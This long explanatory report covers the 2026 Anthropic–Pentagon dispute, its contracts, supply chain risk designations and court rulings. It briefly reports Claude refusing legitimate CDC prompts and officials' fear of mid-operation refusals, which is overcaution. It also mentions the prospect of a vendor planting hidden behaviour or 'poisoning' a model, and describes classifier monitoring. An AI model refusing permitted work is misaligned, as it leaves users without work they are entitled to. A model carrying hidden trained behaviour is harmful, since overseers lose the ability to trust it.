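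In a sworn declaration to the court, Michael said that at a December 4 meeting Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. He was probably describing the same conversation. If his account is right, Anthropic thought it was offering flexibility and the Pentagon heard a demand for a veto. Both reactions make some sense, because a limit the company will lift on request is looser than a flat ban, but an officer with ten minutes to act may prefer a ban he can plan around. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond the two usage limits.

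### The raid in Venezuela

In early January 2026, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir, whose software included Claude, whether the military had used the model in the operation. Anthropic has called the question routine. Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a sign that Anthropic might cut off access, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), which draws on a podcast interview with Michael.

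The Pentagon later used such an episode against Anthropic. In an internal memo of March 2, Michael wrote that during active operations the company's leaders had questioned a use of Claude that its contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor clearly permitted. Michael did not name the operation in the passages the court quoted, but the description fits the Venezuelan raid. The two sides had no lasting disagreement about what the contract allowed. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company did not object to this use. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive who raised the matter had been worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else, and Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use.

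Michael was alarmed by how much the military had come to rely on one supplier. Until shortly before his interview in March, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings. He recalled asking himself "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such operation, with people at risk. He raised the concern with Hegseth, and called it a "whoa moment" for the whole leadership.

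The fear of refusals had some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, the version Anthropic built for national security customers. Still, the incident showed that safety training can unintentionally interfere with legitimate government work.

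### The ultimatum

At the Pentagon's request, Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 to seek a settlement. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He did not describe Claude as unsafe or insecure. The government did not dispute Heck's account in court. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would declare it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act.

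Congress passed that act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. It lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before its other customers' orders. A company that willfully disobeys commits a crime. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the first Trump administration used the act to speed up ventilator production.

Hegseth's threat stretched the act further, because Anthropic was already willing to sell. He wanted to remove two conditions from the sale and, as Axios reported, to make the company "tailor its model to the military's needs". Anthropic could have argued that the act lets the government get a product ahead of other customers, but not order a different one. Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court has had to decide the point in this dispute.

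Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. The Pentagon could fairly reply that a product may be both, since an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when nobody can replace it. That reply explains the worry behind both threats better than it explains the remedies, because the act would have kept Claude in military systems and the designation would have removed it. An unnamed official told Axios that the talks were continuing because "we need them and we need them now."

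### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic refused on February 26. In his public statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. He then defended each exception on different grounds.

He argued that mass domestic surveillance violates Americans' liberties even where it is legal. He gave the example of personal data, which agencies can buy without a warrant and AI can assemble into profiles on a massive scale. To the extent that this is legal, he argued, the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. In his emails to Michael, he had also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He did not object to lawful foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

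Amodei rejected the phrase "all lawful uses" because American law permits domestic surveillance, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). However, he did not say in his statement how many people a search must cover before it counts as "mass" surveillance, and a contract would have to settle that.

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", mostly because AI was not yet reliable enough. He wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, and that the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine were already vital. But he argued that today's models make too many mistakes and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He also thought the weapons needed oversight that did not yet exist, because they could not be trusted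 to exercise a trained soldier's judgment. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

The weapons exception could therefore lapse as the models and safeguards improve, but better models would strengthen the case for the surveillance exception.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that a commander in the middle of an operation cannot stop to ask whether a software company would regard the next step as "fully autonomous", or wait for an executive to answer the phone. Hegseth made the most hostile version of this argument, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump that filed a brief on the government's side, made a calmer one. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s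 Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

This version is more persuasive because it does not depend on Anthropic's motives. Some missile defense systems, for example, must fire within seconds, and Directive 3000.09 already has separate rules for those that an operator supervises. Amodei's definition seems to leave such systems alone, since a person remains in the loop. But that uncertainty could worry an officer who will have to justify his decisions afterwards, and a dispute over the definition could arise just when the system is needed.

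The Pentagon also held that the law already governs both uses. The Fourth Amendment, the surveillance statutes and the directive on autonomous weapons all bind the military, and the people who write and enforce them answer to voters, directly or through the president, while Anthropic's executives do not. On this view, Amodei's remark about the law falling behind counts against him because it implies that a company should forbid by contract what Congress has chosen not to forbid. If the trade in personal data is a scandal, Congress should end it for every agency and supplier at once.

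Equal treatment was also an issue. Michael wanted several labs' models on classified networks so that the military would never again depend on one of them, and he said on the podcast that he meant to give them all "the same exact terms". With uniform terms, staff who switch between models do not have to remember which company forbids what.

Anthropic had answers to much of this. Existing law has a gap where the company wanted its surveillance limit, and the directive is a policy that the secretary can rewrite. Suppliers often attach conditions to their products, and a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers and called it the department's "prerogative" to choose contractors who shared its views. The Pentagon's arguments give it good reason to stop buying Claude, but much weaker support for what it did next.

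### February 27

Fortune (2026) reported before the deadline that the Pentagon had called Amodei a liar with a God complex. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social, his social media platform, that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it would have six months to phase it out. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition.

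A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also ordered the US military's contractors, suppliers and partners not to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The company replied the same day that it had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House, that Hegseth had no legal power to impose such a broad ban, and that it would sue. OpenAI also announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that day.

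Civilian agencies began restricting Anthropic's models without waiting for paperwork. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended the models on its shared AI service. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. Within days, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed.

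### What the formal notice covered

The formal process began only after the public announcement. On March 2, Michael finished his four-page memorandum on the risk. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter on March 4. The letter was based on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law that Congress enacted because it feared foreign parts and software would leave military systems open to attack. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

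Hegseth's letter was far narrower than his post. It excluded Anthropic from purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work or commanding forces, whether the company sold directly or through another contractor. It did not tell contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. A company that makes engines for the Air Force and uses Claude to answer its airline customers' emails would have had to drop Claude under the post, but could keep using it under the letter. Amodei told customers on March 5 that the designation affected only the direct use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of them would notice no difference.

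The difference mattered to Anthropic's survival. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have cut the company off from its main cloud providers, Amazon and Google, because both are defense contractors. Anthropic told the court that the full set of orders could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the maximum value of its Pentagon award.

The Pentagon's chief information officer widened the ban again on March 5, by the court's dating. The new order gave department leaders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks", not only national security systems. The ban also covered defense companies' contracts with the department, but not their other business.

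| Order | Date in 2026 | Who had to act | What they had to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | February 27 | All federal agencies | All use of Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others |
| Hegseth's post | February 27 | Anyone who does business with the military | All commercial activity with Anthropic |
| Formal notice | Signed March 3, received March 4 | The Pentagon and its suppliers | Buying or supplying Anthropic's products for national security systems |
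| Removal memorandum | March 5 | The whole Pentagon, and contractors in their Pentagon work | Use of Anthropic's products, within 180 days |

Hegseth also made a determination on March 3 under a second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic ended up in two courts mainly because there were two determinations, each under a different law.

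### The reasons in Michael's memorandum

Michael's memorandum is the Pentagon's only detailed explanation of why a contract dispute had become a security threat. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the military would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown because the company insisted on its terms, supposedly wanted an approval role, asked questions about an operation and acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

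The technical part of this argument was weak. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it off or read what users type into it. The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before use. Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the scoring cannot block anything.

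A narrower worry is that Anthropic could, in principle, train some hidden behaviour into a model before delivering it, and that testing might miss it. On the podcast Michael spoke of a rogue developer who might "poison the model". This is a reasonable concern for a defense official, but it applies to every lab that supplies the Pentagon, and the government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier in this respect than its rivals. The Pentagon's remaining argument was that it did not trust this particular company. Yet its own counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, when both restrictions were already in the contract.

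### Talks after the break

Hegseth had written that his decision was final, but his negotiator, Michael, kept negotiating. On the morning of March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On March 5, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that the two men were negotiating again. Michael then announced on X that there was no active negotiation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

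A leak in between may explain the change. On March 4 The Information, a technology news site, published a message Amodei had written to his staff within hours of the February 27 announcements. In it he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and complained that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. He apologised for the tone on March 5. The timing suggests that the leak damaged the talks, though neither side has confirmed this.

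Michael's email is awkward for the Pentagon because few officials would hurry to sign a contract with a company they suspected of sabotage. The government gave up one possible defense, that a contract on its own terms would have removed the danger, when its lawyers told the court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Axios reported that by late March, people at Anthropic and around Amodei believed the two sides had nearly reached a deal, and they were urging both to try again.

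### Continued use of Anthropic's models

The military kept using Claude after the break, including in the war with Iran, where AI helped it identify potential targets quickly, according to Ma. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the Pentagon has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in that war and says that people make the final decisions. Amodei had promised to supply the models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition needed. This was consistent with the phase-out that Trump and Hegseth had ordered, but it meant that Anthropic was supporting a war while the government officially considered it too dangerous for national security systems.

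Other parts of the government soon wanted more from Anthropic. On April 7 the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and a program to use it to defend critical software. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials for what the company called "productive and constructive" talks about working together. According to news reports from around that time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency were already deploying it. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the Pentagon. Anthropic has also committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses AI to speed up scientific research.

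The Pentagon's leaders nevertheless kept to their decision. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the orders but left the department free to choose other suppliers, which it did. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*, Michael insisted in early September, after the same judge had struck down the designation under the first law, that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the department and the defense industry. Days later he told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month, Constantin reported. The Maven system had switched months earlier.

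That was slower than planned, since both the six months and the 180 days had run out by the beginning of September. The delay supports Michael's point that the military had come to depend deeply on Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting on September 25. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic and the Pentagon had not agreed on a new contract by early December 2026.

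## What did the companies that reached agreements promise, and can the limits be enforced?

OpenAI said publicly that, under its agreement, the Pentagon would not use its models to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes decisions automatically. The same agreement allows use for "all lawful purposes", the standard that Anthropic had refused. Google and xAI accepted similar language, and outsiders know about any limits in their agreements mainly from leaks. OpenAI has some ability to enforce its limits, mostly through its control of the software, but the contract terms that determine how far this control extends are secret.

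Hegseth had just refused to concede two of these points to Anthropic. *All Lawful Use*, an essay, says observers therefore suspected that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker or even ineffective. OpenAI replied that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, "including Anthropic's".

### The text of February 28

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that OpenAI's agreement was negotiated over just a few days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract the day after announcing the deal.

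The published terms begin by allowing the Pentagon to use OpenAI's model "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements, and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The reference to the law adds nothing to "lawful", and the military decides what its operations require. The protocols might give OpenAI some leverage if they include its own, but the published text doesn't specify whose protocols they are.

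The weapons clause is narrower than OpenAI's red line. The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". So the clause applies only if another rule already requires human control, and few rules do. No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, as Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not the same as control. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the clause forbids very little.

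The clause likewise bars the model from making other high-stakes decisions only where the same authorities require a human to make them. It also repeats the directive's requirement for realistic testing before deployment. The published text does not define "autonomous weapon."

The surveillance clause also relies on existing rules. When the military handles private information for intelligence purposes, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the main intelligence statutes, Executive Order 12333, and Pentagon directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The military may not use the model for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which, read literally, permits monitoring that is subject to almost any constraint. It may use the model for domestic law enforcement only where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit.

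The February text of OpenAI's contract largely adopted the Pentagon's argument that existing law and policy were sufficient limits. Even so, Tillipman explained in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that although OpenAI could not normally go to court to defend other people's Fourth Amendment rights, the contract allowed it to complain that the government had broken their agreement.

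### The March 2 revision

OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to their agreement on March 2, after protests from employees and customers. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI might make legal surveillance possible, according to TechRadar.

Under the first new sentence, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon states that it understands this limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The February text did not mention purchased data.

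OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. OpenAI described this commitment in its own words and did not publish a clause. The weapons language did not change.

### An example: profiles from bought location data

Suppose intelligence analysts at a military command buy a year of location records from a broker. The records cover two million phones in an American city and identify each one by an advertising ID instead of a name. The analysts ask the model to work out where each phone's owner sleeps, works and worships, and to match the results to names.

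The February text would probably allow the request. Agencies may lawfully buy such records, and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that no law stops them from having AI analyse the records, even if that amounts to mass surveillance. The analysts would need a foreign intelligence purpose, but they could record that they were looking for a foreign spy's contacts. They could also argue that the records were not "private information", since the Pentagon's manual counts bought data as publicly available. With a supervisor and written procedures, the monitoring would not be "unconstrained".

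The March text blocks the request as worded, because the analysts are deliberately profiling people in the United States with commercially acquired data, which the second sentence covers. If the analysts worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has searched bought phone data before, they could not use the model at all without a new agreement. But a command's own intelligence staff may not count as an intelligence agency.

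The analysts could also rephrase the request, asking the model to find every phone that stopped at a certain foreign consulate and describe its owner's habits. Their target would be a spy, but the results would incidentally include Americans who had gone there for a visa. Or they might ask which phones were at a protest on a particular Saturday. A lawyer could say that a single search of old records was neither "tracking" nor "monitoring", because both words suggest watching someone over time, but it would be harder to explain why the search was not "surveillance".

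Tillipman warns that "intentionally" is a qualifier that "may swallow the prohibition" because the published parts of the contract do not define domestic surveillance. Whether the analysts had complied could depend on how they described the task, regardless of what information the model produced about Americans. She suggests that a better contract would either define domestic surveillance to cover foreseeable by-products or set rules for handling them.

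The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" is also ambiguous. It may simply reinforce the ban, or it may limit the ban to what the law already forbids. Tillipman leans towards the second reading because the rest of the agreement works that way. The sentence on bought data supports the first, since it would have little effect if the ban covered only what is already illegal. But that sentence records only what "the Department understands", and the Pentagon might later claim a different understanding. The revision is an improvement because it blocks the plainest version of the request, but a determined lawyer could find ways around it.

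### Cloud, software and staff

OpenAI's defense of the agreement relies at least as much on three practical safeguards. The company runs the models in the cloud, controls the safety stack, and has its own security-cleared employees work with the military.

Under cloud-only deployment, the military uses the model over a network and does not install copies on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is largely right for a weapon that must keep working after an enemy jams its radio, but less convincing for a drone with a good connection, which could in principle take instructions from a distant server. Cloud-only deployment also does not prevent the model from choosing targets for another system to attack. It offers no protection in the location-data example, because analysts would do that work on servers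 anyway.

OpenAI's safety stack could block a prohibited request, which no contract clause can do. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over these controls, will not supply a model with its "guardrails off", and can run and update classifiers to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. A classifier could stop the request about two million phones before the model produced any profiles. But it would have to recognise a surveillance task in what may look like ordinary data analysis, and somebody would have to see its alerts. OpenAI has not explained publicly how this works on a classified network, or which of its staff can inspect the military's requests.

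The cleared staff are the hardest safeguard to assess. OpenAI says its engineers help the government, with safety researchers "in the loop", which sounds like oversight. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. A version of OpenAI's contract dated February 27 provides for engineers to help government employees set up and use the system, and allows the company to send the engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. These are technical support duties. An engineer might notice and report a forbidden use, but nothing in the visible text gives that engineer the power to stop it.

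Altman seems to have accepted this. According to Tillipman, he told employees at a company meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions." The February 27 document does have a section called "System Oversight" that may set out stronger powers, but the government blacked out all of it.

In their July 2025 agreements, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI promised to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on their models' performance, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. The arrangement might help a lab understand what the military wants from its models, but it also makes the lab a less independent judge of them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest.

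### If the safety stack blocks a lawful request

Tillipman identified a conflict in OpenAI's deal between the Pentagon's right to use the model for all lawful purposes and OpenAI's control of safety software that can refuse some of them. If the software blocks a lawful request, the published text does not settle which provision prevails. In its explanation of the agreement, OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the software, but it has not published the clause that grants this.

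The Pentagon's general position is clearer. Tillipman interprets Hegseth's January order against usage policy constraints as covering technical refusals as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration has proposed a similar rule that would bar AI systems used by civilian agencies from refusing requests because of the vendor's policies. The White House memorandum of June 2026 also restricts changes to systems that troops depend on. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's claim that it can update its classifiers as it sees fit, at least when an update would block something the military already does.

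Altman's defense was partly commercial. He told staff he hoped OpenAI would have the best models and that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If he is right, OpenAI is best able to keep its safeguards while its models are clearly better than the alternatives.

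The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a disputed document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to amend their 2025 contract. Under the amendment, OpenAI would test and refine "Mission Models", meaning models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an amendment with the same number.

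OpenAI denies that it ever accepted this wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase at OpenAI's request. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. Days after that, the lawyer said it was not the final text and promised to supply the correct one later. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

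A mix-up over drafts is plausible, and both parties deny that the contract contains the clause. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had given The Intercept the correct version by the time it published in September. The February 27 contract has a section on mission models with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

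Evans's account confirms that the Pentagon proposed the wording. Khlaaf takes "minimal refusal" to mean few or no safeguards, but it could also mean something more modest. An intelligence analyst may need a summary of a conversation about bombs, which a consumer chatbot would refuse to provide. OpenAI could reduce such refusals and still block mass surveillance, but outsiders would need to read the final clause to know whether it did.

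### Whether the contract freezes the law

The Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, which could weaken contract limits that refer to them. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the government would still have to meet those standards when using OpenAI's models, even if it later relaxed the rules.

If the full contract supports this, the promise is substantial, because it would bind the Pentagon to more than whatever law is in force at the time. The published text supports it only partly. It cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023, which Washington Technology treats as suggestive but not conclusive. However, that dated reference is in the sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control mentions only "Department policy", with no date. The text also gives the years in which Congress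 passed the surveillance statutes, but those years only identify the laws, which Congress has amended many times since.

This became a practical matter when the June memorandum ordered a new version of the directive. If the Pentagon weakened its testing rules, OpenAI could point to the 2023 date and insist on the old ones, but if it weakened the rules on human judgment, OpenAI would have to rely on wording it has not published. A freeze would also preserve the legal gap on bought data, so OpenAI has to rely on the sentences it added in March to cover that.

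### What OpenAI could do about a breach

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, "as with any contract". Under an ordinary federal procurement contract, however, a company in a dispute with the government must typically keep working and seek compensation later. The Pentagon made its 2025 awards to the four labs as "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form of deal for research and prototypes that falls outside ordinary procurement rules. OpenAI's classified deal is probably one too, since it seems to amend the 2025 award. Under such an agreement, a company can terminate, or get a dispute heard, only on the terms it negotiated. OpenAI has published none of those terms.

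Even a strong right to terminate works slowly. In the location-data example, OpenAI would first have to discover the profiles and then show that the analysts had acted intentionally, perhaps despite a Pentagon legal opinion that they had not. Ending the contract would not delete the profiles. Tillipman argues more generally that the government is often the only party interpreting the rules at the moment of use, while a dispute may take months or years to resolve.

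The Pentagon might also refuse to let a company withdraw its model. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, officials were ready to use "government powers" to keep it until they had a replacement. Companies that saw how Anthropic was treated will probably hesitate to accuse the Pentagon of a breach. Threatening to leave may still give a company some leverage in private, because replacing a model that many units use takes months, but it does almost nothing for a person whom the military has wrongly profiled.

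### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

xAI reached its deal first. The company agreed in February to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems, and press reports of the deal appeared on February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* also mentioned the agreement. xAI accepted "any lawful purpose", as OpenAI and Google later did, according to Fortune (2026). Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has announced any limits of the kind OpenAI published.

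Google followed in late April, amending its existing Pentagon contract to make Gemini available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", Tom's Hardware reported. Google confirmed the work in general terms, saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" that supports national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

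Most of what outsiders know about Google's terms comes from The Information and its unnamed sources. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* relied on that reporting and described the agreement as lacking the restrictions in Anthropic's contract. But Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reported that the two sides agreed the military should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Both accounts may be right, because Google reportedly has no veto over how the government uses its models, so the language may express an intention that Google cannot enforce. The phrase about human oversight may also apply to surveillance, not just weapons, in which case the agreement would allow a mass surveillance program with proper supervision.

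Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). This may be the most important difference between the two deals, because if Gemini refused to build the location profiles, the Pentagon could ask Google to change the settings, which Google has apparently promised to help with.

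On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. Nvidia is best known for its chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large cloud services. Reflection, a start-up, had not yet released a model when Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked in July why the Pentagon had chosen it.

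The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted scope as "lawful operational use" and gives no other terms. The department praised developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities". Oracle (2026) described its agreement as "for lawful use".

Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. She wanted to know whether the terms were identical, what safeguards they contained on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and whether the Pentagon had offered anyone narrower language than it offered Anthropic. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed between February 28 and May 1. If they had, the clauses OpenAI published might no longer be in force. Evans told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement still reflected the three red lines, which is some reassurance.

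The Intercept's documents do not establish what Google and xAI agreed to. Those about the two companies contain no section on oversight, but they cover earlier prototype work. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the companies' classified-network agreements, which may include such a section.

### How Anthropic's terms compare

Anthropic's original contract had no clause allowing all lawful uses, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the blogger thezvi. The company wanted its two exceptions to apply even when the government considered a use lawful, which made them stronger, as written, than anything OpenAI published in February. The request for two million profiles would have violated Anthropic's surveillance limit regardless of the law on data brokers.

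Anthropic was much weaker on enforcement because it could neither see nor block a forbidden use. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. When the military used Claude through Palantir, the limits may also have depended partly on a separate commercial agreement between Anthropic and Palantir.

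OpenAI's criticism of other labs for relying mainly on usage policies therefore has some merit. Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's control over its cloud deployment may restrict the military more in practice than the express terms Anthropic wanted. That would be an odd result, since the Pentagon broke with Anthropic rather than let a private company constrain its operations. How much OpenAI's control restricts the military depends on whether the Pentagon can override the company's safety stack, which is covered in the unpublished part of the contract.

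| Company | Classified-network deal | Permitted use | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In use before the 2026 break | No "all lawful uses" clause | Bars mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | Anthropic could not see or block uses |
| xAI (SpaceX) | February 2026; announced again May 1 | Any lawful purpose | None published | None published |
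| OpenAI | February 27, 2026; revised March 2; announced again May 1 | All lawful purposes | Weapons limit tied to law and policy; ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data | OpenAI claims full discretion; the clause is unpublished |
| Google | Late April 2026; announced again May 1 | Any lawful government purpose | Reported language on both, but no veto | Google reportedly adjusts safety settings on request |
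| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | May 1, 2026 | Lawful operational use | None published | None published |

The March revision also brought OpenAI closer to Anthropic's position on surveillance than either OpenAI or the Pentagon has acknowledged. If the revision's sentence on bought data means what it appears to, the Pentagon agreed to give up a lawful use of the model three days after punishing Anthropic for insisting on such exceptions. If the sentence forbids only what was already illegal, the Pentagon's position is consistent, but OpenAI's customers and employees got much less than the company told them.

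## What have the courts ruled?

Two federal courts have ruled on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, with opposite results. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco struck down one of Hegseth's two supply chain risk designations, along with the broader orders that he and Trump had posted online. On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, which Hegseth had made the same day as the first but under a different law. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems for now because it needs only one valid designation to do so.

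### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic filed two separate cases on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. When Congress passed 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in 2010, it created no special route for excluded suppliers to bring challenges. Anthropic therefore sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets federal district judges set aside unlawful agency decisions. It could also challenge the online posts in that suit. The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allows challenges only in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) treats the laws as separate authorities, each with its own designation.

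| | 2010 law (§ 3252) | 2018 law (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
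| Notice to the supplier | None required by the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond before the decision, unless the need is urgent |
| Less intrusive measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The agency head must find the same |
| Reviewing court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

Both laws also require consultation with procurement or technology officials, a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and notice to Congress. The government had made little use of either law, so the judges had few earlier cases to guide them. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called the designation under the 2010 law unprecedented, and Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, described the 2018 law as rarely used.

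### The interim rulings

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the designation under the 2010 law while the case continued. The Pentagon could still change suppliers.

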